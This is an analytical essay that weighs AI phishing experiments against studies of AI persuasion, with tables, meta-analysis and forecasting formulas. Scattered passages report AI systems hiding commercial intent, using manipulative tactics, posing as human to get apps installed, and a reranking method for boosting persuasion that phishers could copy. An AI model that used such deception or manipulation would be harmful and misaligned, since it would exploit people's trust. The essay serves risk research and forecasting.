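In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people took part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81.7% higher than in debates between humans. Without that information, GPT-4's lead was smaller and could easily have been chance (p = 0.31).

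These human debaters had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid their human persuaders for success. In their main experiment, 1,242 people either took a ten-question quiz or tried to influence someone taking it. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

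When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of questions right. Misleading arguments from humans reduced this to 62.4%, and Claude's reduced it to 55.1%, a fall almost twice as large. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3's overall lead over the earlier human persuaders was not statistically significant.

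Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including early versions of these two. On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour. But the results varied a lot, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Together, the type of model, the topic and the format (conversation or single message) seemed to explain most of these differences. But with only 12 results, three factors can seem to explain a lot by luck.

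This meta-analysis includes only studies found by May 2025, and seven of its 12 results came from single messages, most of them written by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do in conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger opponents. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

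The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

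| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) | AI's effect divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The last column is calculated from the other two and is roughly equivalent to a click ratio. In phishing, the ratios against skilled humans since 2024 range from 0.43 in Braunschweig to 1.24 in Hoxhunt's last test. Someone who relied only on phishing results would therefore have underestimated how well AI can argue. This is partly because the phishing experiments used older or smaller models, but the format of the task also matters.

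### Why conversation helps AI more than email does

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. Elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI roughly match the debaters' message length and reply time. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% interval of −1.7 to 1.6.

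The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of humans and versions of the AI, those that made more claims also tended to change more minds. The experiment did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, but the volume of information is a plausible reason for the AI's advantage.

A phishing email gives AI little chance to use this advantage. The recipient reads one short message, and a human attacker can take as long as they like to write it. Phishing is therefore closer to the experiment with the slowed-down AI. When Bethany and colleagues gave GPT-4 and a professional the same story to write up, the two did about equally well, which fits both the 0.0 and the near-tie in the meta-analysis. So phishing and persuasion results agree fairly well when the formats are similar, but a tie at writing emails is weak evidence of how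 an AI will do in a long conversation.

In an earlier study by much the same team, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Conversations changed opinions more than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

Speed helps AI in phishing too, but mainly by making each message cheaper, whereas in a conversation it makes each attempt more persuasive.

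### Changing minds and getting people to act

Most of these experiments measured opinions, while phishing experiments count actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two persuasion experiments that did measure actions, with a total of 14,779 British adults. An AI spent an average of seven minutes encouraging each person to sign one of eight real petitions. Those who were willing could then go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. This is much like following a phishing link and filling in a form, except that the petition was genuine.

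The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. But how much a version of the AI changed opinions was only weakly related to how much it increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

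These correlations are imprecise because there were so few versions to compare. Their 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so a moderate link is possible. But other evidence suggests that the two effects work differently. Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a strategy that combined all the techniques.

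The AI also influenced different people in each case. It changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and it got extra signatures mainly from those who did. Getting a supporter to sign is more like getting a professor to accept a conference invitation than like changing an opponent's mind. If signatures barely predict opinion change on the same petition, clicks on fake invitations are unlikely to predict opinion change any better.

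Other studies confirm that AI can be very good at steering people who are already willing to do something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 people to choose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when an AI helped them choose and 22.4% of the time when they used a search engine, little more than the 20% expected from random choice. When the researchers told the AI to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% of people detected them.

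This experiment resembles phishing in that people already wanted a book and didn't know the AI's real purpose. But it compared the AI with a search engine, so it doesn't show whether a human bookseller with the same hidden aim would have done as well.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professionals at getting people to act. In their fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers increased them by 7 pence. This is the AI's largest lead over professionals in any of these studies, but little money was at stake, and fundraisers who usually talk to people may be at a disadvantage in text.

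### How long the effect lasts

A phishing email succeeds as soon as the victim acts, so phishing experiments don't measure how long persuasion lasts. In political persuasion, whether the effect matters may depend on how long it lasts. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after one month.

The 2026 comparison with debaters and canvassers included a follow-up survey five to ten months after the conversations. Among respondents, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

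This decay would matter little to a fraudster, who keeps the money even if the victim later regrets sending it. But it matters a great deal to someone trying to win an election in six months, unless they can keep talking to voters. A forecaster should therefore not treat a high click rate as evidence of lasting influence.

### Personal details, model size and accuracy

Personalisation seems to help much more in phishing than in political argument. Among comparable people in Braunschweig, AI-tailored emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones. In the 2025 study of political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information such as the person's age, party and reasons for their current opinion. This added an average of 0.43 points, or about 5%, to an effect of around 9 points.

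The earlier debate experiment, in which GPT-4 clearly beat humans only when it had personal information, suggests a larger benefit. But it had 820 participants, compared with nearly 77,000 in the later study, so the later study's small estimate is more reliable, at least for political issues. One likely reason for the contrast with phishing is that a personal detail makes an email look as if it comes from someone who knows the recipient, whereas knowing a person's age doesn't make an argument about railways more credible. People also reveal what they care about as they talk, so an AI in a conversation may gain little from a profile prepared in advance.

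Larger models were more persuasive on average. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect on opinions. The relationship was too weak to detect, however, among models that companies such as OpenAI had already refined in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in their effect. None of the phishing experiments has tested whether model size affects clicks.

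The 2025 study also tested a technique that phishers could copy. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on records of past conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. A second model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, which was at least as large as the effect of one version of GPT-4o.

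Training open models to imitate successful conversations, by contrast, had no clear effect on persuasion. The Braunschweig team used a method closer to this when they trained their email writer on sample emails. A criminal service with records of which lures got clicks could try the more effective method, so small models may not always phish badly, although nobody has shown that the method works as well for emails.

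Accuracy plays a different role in phishing than in persuasion. In political conversations, people seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive.

A wrong personal detail, such as the target's employer, can give away a phishing email, while few people would notice a wrong figure in a debate about transport policy. A persuasive AI that makes many loosely checked claims could therefore be poor at spear phishing unless its research on the target is reliable.

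Deception had another limit in the quiz experiment. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point per question. People followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while it argued for a wrong one, and 72.6% of the time otherwise. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust it. Such distrust wouldn't hinder a phisher who sends only one email, but it might hinder a fraudster who needs a victim's trust for weeks.

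### The same models at both tasks

The best test would have several models write phishing emails for real inboxes and also try to change people's opinions. If the models that got the most clicks also changed the most minds, phishing results would be useful for forecasting persuasion. No published experiment seems to have done this.

Separate experiments have tested some of the same models on both tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the Harvard experts at phishing and beat paid persuaders in the quiz. GPT-4 roughly tied with a professional at writing phishing emails in Bethany's study, and did about as well as humans or better in the debates. These results are compatible with success at phishing predicting success at persuasion, but the human opponents differed too much between experiments to show how strong the relationship is.

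*Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, comes closest to a proper test. Four models chatted with online participants. In one experiment, the models tried to persuade people to click a suspicious link, find a researcher's email address or run obscure computer code. In another, they argued for the right or wrong answer to simple factual questions.

| Model | Clicked the link | Found the address | Ran the code | Average shift towards a wrong answer (points) |
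|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 4% | 4% | 9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 18% | 18% | 14% | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 12% | 17% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34% | 9% | 11% | −1 |

Gemini 1.0 Pro did best both at getting clicks and at misleading people about facts. The correlation between these two results across the four models is 0.63, but four models are far too few to establish a pattern. Gemini 1.0 Pro did worst at the other two requests, so success at getting clicks did not predict success even at getting people to comply with other requests. The four models showed no significant differences in a test of charity fundraising.

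The models were also chatting with study participants, who had reason to trust whatever appeared on the screen. Human persuaders shifted people about 23 points towards wrong answers, far more than any of these 2024 models did, but Claude beat humans at a similar task in the quiz experiment. The table is therefore weak evidence about whether success at phishing predicts success at persuasion, and no evidence about what current models can do.

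### Whether a common cause is enough

One argument that success at phishing predicts success at persuasion is that AI has improved at both over the same few years. In 2023, human experts usually wrote better lures than AI, and most early studies of persuasion found no clear winner. By 2025 Hoxhunt's agent was beating its red team, and by 2026 AI was beating champion debaters. General improvements in language models, such as better reasoning about what people want, could explain both trends.

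But if general ability drives success at both phishing and persuasion, a forecaster who knows that a new model is much more capable than the last one should already expect it to be more persuasive. A phishing experiment with that model adds information only if the model does better or worse than its general ability would suggest. Even then, the difference may come from something specific to phishing, such as a good choice of story or accurate web research.

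Phishing and persuasion may also reward different tactics. Chen and colleagues report that human-written phishing relies heavily on authority and scarcity and less on building a relationship. For instance, an email might mention a deadline set by someone important. An email has to combine its tactics in one message, while AI-written phone scams that run over several turns introduce them gradually.

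Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found that pressure can fail in conversation. They had Gemini 3 Pro try to influence people in Britain, the United States and India. When they told it to use manipulative tactics, it used them in 30.3% of its messages about public policy, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet it was no more successful at changing people's opinions. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it appealed to fear or guilt. The AI may have used these appeals more with people who were already resisting, so the appeals may not have caused the failures. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the threats common in phishing would work in a political discussion.

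### Which kinds of manipulation phishing resembles

The DeepMind study is also the best evidence on whether success at persuasion carries over from one topic to another. Its 10,101 participants either talked to the AI or read cards with arguments for one side. The topic was a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds or a choice between two invented health supplements. Afterwards, participants could donate some of their bonus to a campaign, invest it or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The table compares the results for the cards with those for the AI when it used manipulative tactics.

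| Subject | Switched sides: AI | Switched sides: cards | Committed money: AI | Committed money: cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 31% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | 65% | 35% | 62% | 52% |
| Health | 55% | 46% | 11% | 10% |

The figures for switching sides include only people who started on the other side. The AI had a large effect on investment choices and a much smaller one on health choices. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in one subject do not reliably predict results in another. Some of the difference may come from the cards, which were unusually persuasive for health, or from the model's safety training on medical topics. But if the same model in the same chat format gets such different results across subjects, an email experiment should be an even less reliable guide to a political conversation.

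Phishing results should transfer best to other forms of impersonation, such as a text message from a fake bank or a fake request from a manager to change payment details. The sender still needs a plausible identity and a story that suits the target, and the victim still has to act before checking. The results should transfer slightly less well to phone calls because the caller has to respond to questions, which AI may do better than we would predict from its emails.

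Long scams resemble phishing mainly at the start. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, in which scammers build a friendship or romance and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Workers first message many strangers and pick out promising replies. They spend weeks gaining each victim's trust, and senior staff then take over to extract the money. A better opening message could help with the first stage, but a click rate is weak evidence of success in the weeks of conversation that follow.

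Gressel and colleagues also tested the second stage. For a week, 22 volunteers each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, believing both were human. One was an AI system that made typing mistakes and delayed its replies. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers (ten people) and the human partners with 18% (four people). Volunteers also trusted the AI more.

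However, the human partners were university employees with six hours of training, not professional scammers, and they recommended a different app than the AI did. The test also had only 22 people, too few for a precise estimate of the AI's advantage. It is still more relevant to romance scams than any phishing experiment, because it measured whether trust built over several days led someone to do as asked.

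Donations, petitions and sales are less like phishing, because the organisation or product can be real. They still resemble it in an important way when the AI only has to get a willing person to act. Phishing results may therefore roughly indicate how easily AI can redirect someone's existing intentions, but probably not how much it can change those intentions.

Changing political beliefs has the least in common with phishing. It usually involves open disagreement, it benefits from long conversations full of factual claims, and how much it matters depends on what people still believe months later. Experiments have now measured all of this directly, with thousands of people and much newer models. Forecasters who know those results have little reason to revise their view of AI's political influence based on a phishing click rate.

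## How large an update the evidence supports

Four experiments sent emails written by AI and by skilled humans to real inboxes and published enough detail to calculate an interval for the click ratio. This count excludes Hoxhunt's tests, because it is unclear how many emails its red team sent, and the 2023 Harvard experiment, because its ratio depends on which recruits one counts.

| Experiment | Human writer | Click ratio (95% interval) |
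|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 2024 | Experts, one email for the whole group | 0.99 (0.60 to 1.7) |
| Braunschweig | A researcher, a separate email for each person | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.62) |
| Bethany and colleagues | A communications professional, one email per story | 1.11 (0.99 to 1.25) |
| IBM, 2023 | Social engineers, one email for everyone | 0.79 (0.60 to 1.02) |

### Why a single average misleads

Researchers usually combine ratios on a logarithmic scale, where half as many clicks (0.5) and twice as many (2) are equally far from parity (1). They weight each result by the inverse of its sampling variance, which measures how much the result could vary by chance, so large experiments count for more. The weighted average for these four experiments is 0.98, with a 95% interval of 0.89 to 1.09, which looks like precise evidence that AI and skilled humans are equally good at phishing.

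But the calculation assumes that all four experiments were measuring the same true ratio. A standard check, Cochran's Q, adds up how far the results lie from their average:

Q = sum of weight × (ln(ratio) − ln(average))²

If the results differed only by chance, Q would be about 3. It is 27.5, and chance would produce a value that high about once in 200,000 such sets of experiments. The average also depends mostly on Bethany's experiment, which has 75% of the weight.

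Most of the disagreement among the four experiments comes from Braunschweig. Differences as large as those among the other three would occur by chance about 6% of the time, but a gap as wide as the one between Harvard and Braunschweig would occur less than 1% of the time. Averaging only Harvard and Braunschweig gives 0.57, which lies outside Harvard's interval. Braunschweig was the only experiment in which the human wrote to each person separately, and it used the smallest AI models. Either difference could explain its low ratio.

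The average also depends on which experiments it includes. Adding Hoxhunt's March 2025 test would raise it from 0.98 to 1.15, assuming that Hoxhunt's red team and AI agent sent the same number of emails.

A better method, a random-effects model, allows the true ratio to differ between settings and estimates how much it varies. It gives an average ratio of 0.79, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.19. The range for a new setting, such as a hospital or a bank, is wider, running from 0.33 to 1.9 if the estimated variation between settings is exactly right. Four experiments are too few to estimate that variation well, and the usual allowance for this widens the range to between 0.12 and 5.2. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about which side would do better in a new setting.

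### A formula for the update

A forecaster can still learn something from each experiment. One simple way to calculate how much is to move the forecast part of the way towards the result:

new forecast = old forecast + w × (result − old forecast)

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + sampling variance + bias variance)

The forecasts and the result are logarithms of click ratios. The surprise is the difference between the result and the old forecast, and w is the share of it that the forecaster adds to the old forecast. The prior variance measures how unsure the forecaster was before the experiment. The bias variance covers all the reasons other than chance that an experiment could differ from the situation the forecaster cares about, such as unusual recipients or an unrepresentative story.

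Suppose a forecaster expects AI to get 0.80 times as many clicks as an expert, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The forecaster then sees about a two-thirds chance that the true ratio is between 0.49 and 1.3, and a 33% chance that AI at least matches the expert. Suppose also that the standard deviation from bias is 0.5. These numbers and all the updates calculated from them are illustrative. However, the variation between the four experiments is about 0.39 on the same scale, which suggests that a bias of this size is reasonable.

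The Harvard result has a sampling variance of 0.07, so:

w = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.07 + 0.25) ≈ 0.44

ln(new ratio) = −0.223 + 0.44 × 0.217 ≈ −0.128

The forecast rises from 0.80 to about 0.88. The Braunschweig result alone would lower it to about 0.60. Using both results gives 0.69, and adding the results from Bethany's team and IBM brings it back to 0.79. The forecaster has still learned something, because the spread has fallen from 0.5 to 0.23.

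Larger samples alone would raise w only a little, because they don't reduce bias. If the Harvard team had sent a million emails, the sampling variance would have been close to zero, but w would have risen only from 0.44 to 0.50. An experiment that cut the bias spread to 0.2 and the sampling spread to 0.1, perhaps by testing many stories and several human writers on unwarned staff, would have a w of 0.83.

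### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | After Harvard | After Braunschweig | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Forecaster starts at 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Forecaster starts at 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Confident forecaster (prior spread 0.2) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Very unsure forecaster (prior spread 1.0) | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
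| Trustworthy experiments (bias spread 0.2) | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Untrustworthy experiments (bias spread 1.0) | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

In every row, Braunschweig lowers the forecast, and the forecast that uses both experiments is below parity. Even the forecaster who initially thought AI was better than experts ends at 0.81.

The formula treats the biases in different experiments as independent, but the Harvard and Braunschweig experiments both recruited at universities. A second university experiment should therefore probably count for less. The formula also does not account for the ceiling on click rates. When 54% of people click on the expert's email, as at Harvard, the ratio of the AI's click rate to the expert's cannot exceed 1.85, even if everyone clicks on the AI's email.

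The formula also treats bias as equally likely to help or hurt the AI. This is a more serious problem, because all four experiments used old models and so probably understate what AI can do now. A forecaster can correct for this by multiplying each result by an assumed gain in AI clicks from newer models. Starting from a 33% chance that AI at least matches the expert, the table shows the chance after this correction. It uses the Harvard, Bethany and IBM results for an expert who sends the same email to many people, and only the Braunschweig result for one who tailors every email.

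| Assumed gain in AI clicks from newer models | Expert sends one email to many people | Expert tailors every email |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 8% |
| 30% | 65% | 14% |
| 100% | 94% | 30% |

Applying the same correction to all four experiments is crude, since ChatGPT in 2023 had more room to improve than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. But the table shows that how much newer models have improved and whether the expert tailors the emails both matter more than any reported click rate. None of the experiments measured the improvement from newer models.

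### From phishing to persuasion

Someone who wants to forecast persuasion needs one more assumption, about transfer:

change in persuasion forecast = r × (persuasion spread ÷ phishing spread) × change in phishing forecast

Both changes are on the logarithmic scale, and r is the correlation the forecaster expects between AI's performance relative to humans at phishing and its performance relative to humans at persuasion. The two forecasts change by the same amount if r is 1 and the spreads are equal, while phishing results should not change the persuasion forecast at all if r is 0.

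With r at 0.3 and equal spreads, the Harvard result raises the forecast of AI's persuasiveness relative to humans by about 3%.

| Correlation r | Change after Harvard | Change after Braunschweig |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1% | −3% |
| 0.3 | +3% | −8% |
| 0.6 | +6% | −16% |
| 1.0 | +10% | −25% |

The correlation of 0.3 between models' performance at phishing and at persuasion is a guess, because no published experiment seems to have tested enough models at both to measure it. But even if the correlation were perfect, the tie in the Harvard experiment would raise the forecast for AI persuasion by only 10%.

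Direct evidence about persuasion shrinks these changes further, because a forecaster who has read the experiments on political conversations is less uncertain about persuasion than about phishing. If their spread for persuasion is half as wide as their spread for phishing, every percentage in the table roughly halves.

The Braunschweig column also shows a limit of the method. Few people would lower their estimate of how well a leading model argues about politics because a much smaller model wrote mediocre conference invitations. Readers who attribute the low ratio to the small models, or to problems specific to phishing such as extracting facts from web pages, should use a lower r for that experiment.

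### What published forecasts rest on

Heiding and colleagues forecast directly from click rates that, if progress continues, models' deceptive capabilities "will soon surpass human experts". The Harvard tie gives this forecast some support when the expert sends one email to a whole group, much less when the expert tailors each email, and almost none for deception outside email.

Other well-known forecasts rely much less on phishing experiments. In its January 2024 assessment, NCSC rated how much AI would help different attackers with social engineering, phishing and passwords over the next two years. It expected "uplift" for states and organised criminals, and "significant uplift (from low base)" for novices. This fits the experiments, in which AI-written emails had a larger advantage over generic emails than over emails written by experts.

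NCSC's assessment to 2027 cites no phishing experiment. It mentions social engineering only in a list of tasks for which attackers are almost certainly already using AI. NCSC expects the most significant development to be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws, and considers fully automated, advanced end-to-end attacks unlikely by 2027. In a newer forecast, which RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* describes, NCSC says attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. Evidence about phishing lures has little bearing on these predictions about software.

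The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research by an international group of experts, reproduces one of the AI's phishing emails from the Harvard experiment as an example of persuasive content. It also cites the experiment to show that AI agents can research their targets. But the seven rows in its table of measured effects cover subjects such as policy issues, conspiracy theories and trivia, not phishing. The Harvard click rates therefore do not seem to have influenced its estimate of how persuasive AI is.

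According to the review, AI content could become more persuasive as models improve, as people come to depend on them, and as developers train them on user feedback. But the review finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective outside the laboratory. Persuasion is also limited because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and because people may hear competing views. The first limit applies to phishing too, since a criminal still has to get the email delivered. The second applies much less, because the victim usually doesn't get a competing message saying the link is fake.

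In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in a social media post that AI would achieve superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The prediction now looks fairly good for text conversations, but the evidence for it comes from experiments on persuasion rather than phishing.

### How AI companies treat persuasion

AI companies also set thresholds, levels of capability at which a model would need extra safeguards. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks, each graded from low to critical. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

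One critic told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had made a mistake in dropping persuasion as a tracked risk, because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the decision reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly dangerous than help with biological weapons. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, the level below a tracked risk.

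A later document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where its approach "remains exploratory", so no click rate could push a model over a manipulation threshold. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The definition also fits phishing poorly. It focuses on influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Severe harm includes an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. To reach the financial threshold, a single phishing incident would have to cost about a third of the $3.05 billion that victims of business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025. OpenAI may change its approach, since it was preparing another version of the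 Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for three misuse risks: harmful manipulation, cyber attacks, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. The company tests new models for signs that they are approaching such a level. It has also introduced a lower level for weapons, but not for manipulation.

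Google DeepMind (2026) calls the manipulation threshold exploratory. The tests it describes, such as the study by Akbulut and colleagues, measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics work on human participants. These tests are closer to the threshold than a phishing experiment because they measure changes in beliefs as well as actions. A phishing click is also a change in behaviour, but one successful email does not show that a model can change behaviour systematically.

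### Six separate updates

The table shows roughly how far the phishing experiments should move different forecasts. The first row assumes that newer models get 30% more clicks. The sizes are illustrative and apply to someone who has not already taken the experiments into account.

| Forecast | Direction | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI at least matches an expert with one cold email | Depends on the expert | From 33% to 65% if the expert sends one email to many people, or to 14% if the expert tailors |
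| Cost of a tailored email | Down | Expected saving rises from tenfold to about 34-fold |
| Number of phishing attacks | Up | Perhaps fourfold for tailored emails, well under 1% for all phishing |
| Fraud losses | Up | About 1% of all reported losses |
| AI's ability to change opinions, relative to humans | Unclear | Between −8% and +3% |
| Superhuman manipulation | Almost none | From 20% to about 19% |

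Forecasts of cost should change the most because the measured difference is so large. In Braunschweig, an AI-tailored email cost 3 cents instead of $3.50, about 117 times less. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to cut the cost tenfold and considered the prior and the bias equally uncertain. Then w is 0.5, and the new forecast is √(10 × 117) ≈ 34-fold. Some forecasters already knew the cost was this low and should update much less. Czybik and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Hazell had AI write emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament for a few cents each, without sending them.

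Nobody has measured how much the number of attacks rises when costs fall. If every tenfold fall in cost doubled the number of tailored emails, a hundredfold fall would quadruple it. But Barracuda estimates that tailored emails make up about 0.1% of phishing, so quadrupling them would raise the total by about 0.3%. The effect on harm could be much larger, because Barracuda linked these emails to most data breaches. Forecasts of phishing should therefore treat tailored emails separately.

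The experiments also add little to NCSC's forecast that AI is "highly likely" to increase the volume and impact of intrusions. The British government uses that term for a chance of roughly 80–90%. Suppose someone starts at 85% and thinks cheap AI tailoring had a 95% chance of appearing if the forecast is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. Seeing it appear would raise their estimate to 87%, which is still "highly likely".

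For fraud losses, the effect of better writing has to pass through several steps. Suppose half of reported business email compromise starts with an email that AI could improve, AI makes those emails 25% more successful, and half of this gain survives the later obstacles:

$3.05 billion × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ $0.19 billion

That is about 6% of losses from business email compromise and 1% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025. A rise in the number of attacks could add more.

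Experiments on persuasion should change a forecast of opinion change much more than phishing results do. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on opinions was about 1.6 times that of elite debaters. A forecaster who expected the AI and the debaters to tie, with the same spreads of 0.5 for the prior and for bias, should raise the expected ratio by about 26%, compared with 3% for the Harvard phishing result.

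Superhuman manipulation would mean using deception or pressure to get people to believe or do things more reliably than the best human manipulators can. AI's tie with humans in the Harvard email experiment and its loss in the Braunschweig one are weak evidence either way. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of superhuman manipulation at 20%, and considers the Harvard result 1.2 times as likely if AI has that ability as if it doesn't, and the Braunschweig result 0.8 times as likely. Together, the two results would lower the forecast to about 19%.

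A much better phishing result for AI would justify a larger update. If a leading model got three times as many clicks as experts writing tailored emails in a very large experiment, the forecaster who started at 0.80 would nearly double the expected ratio for phishing. With r at 0.3 and equal spreads, the forecast of AI's persuasiveness relative to humans would rise by about 22%.

Hackenburg and colleagues provide stronger evidence that AI is already superhuman at persuasion in text. In their first two experiments, they made 318 estimates of individual human persuaders' effects, covering 275 people, and none exceeded the AI's average. The best individual, a coached debater, shifted opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, 4.0 points less than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending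 on the group of persuaders.

These results are stronger evidence of superhuman persuasion than of superhuman manipulation, because the researchers told the AI to persuade people by providing information. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance that AI is a superhuman manipulator, and considers the results twice as likely if it is as if it isn't, would raise that chance to 33%, far more than the phishing experiments justify.

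### How each view would change the assumptions

Supporters of a large, moderate or small update could all accept the formula and still reach different conclusions. The table starts from the forecast of 0.80 and uses the Harvard and Braunschweig results, with assumptions each side might choose.

| View | Changed assumptions | Click ratio forecast | Change in persuasion forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
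| None of the three | – | 0.69 | −4% |
| Large update | Newer models add 30% to the Harvard ratio and double the Braunschweig one; Braunschweig's bias spread is 1.0; r is 0.8 | 0.97 | +17% |
| Moderate update | Bias spread is 0.2 for Braunschweig and 0.8 for Harvard | 0.52 | −12% |
| Small update | Prior spread is 0.2; r is 0.1 | 0.76 | −0.5% |

Supporters of a large update would object most to using old results without correcting for progress, and they are right that some correction is needed, probably a bigger one for the small Braunschweig models. A correlation of 0.8 is much harder to defend, because even on the same petitions, how much the AI changed opinions was only weakly related to how many signatures it gained. If the correlation were 0.3, the other assumptions in that row would raise the persuasion forecast by only 6%.

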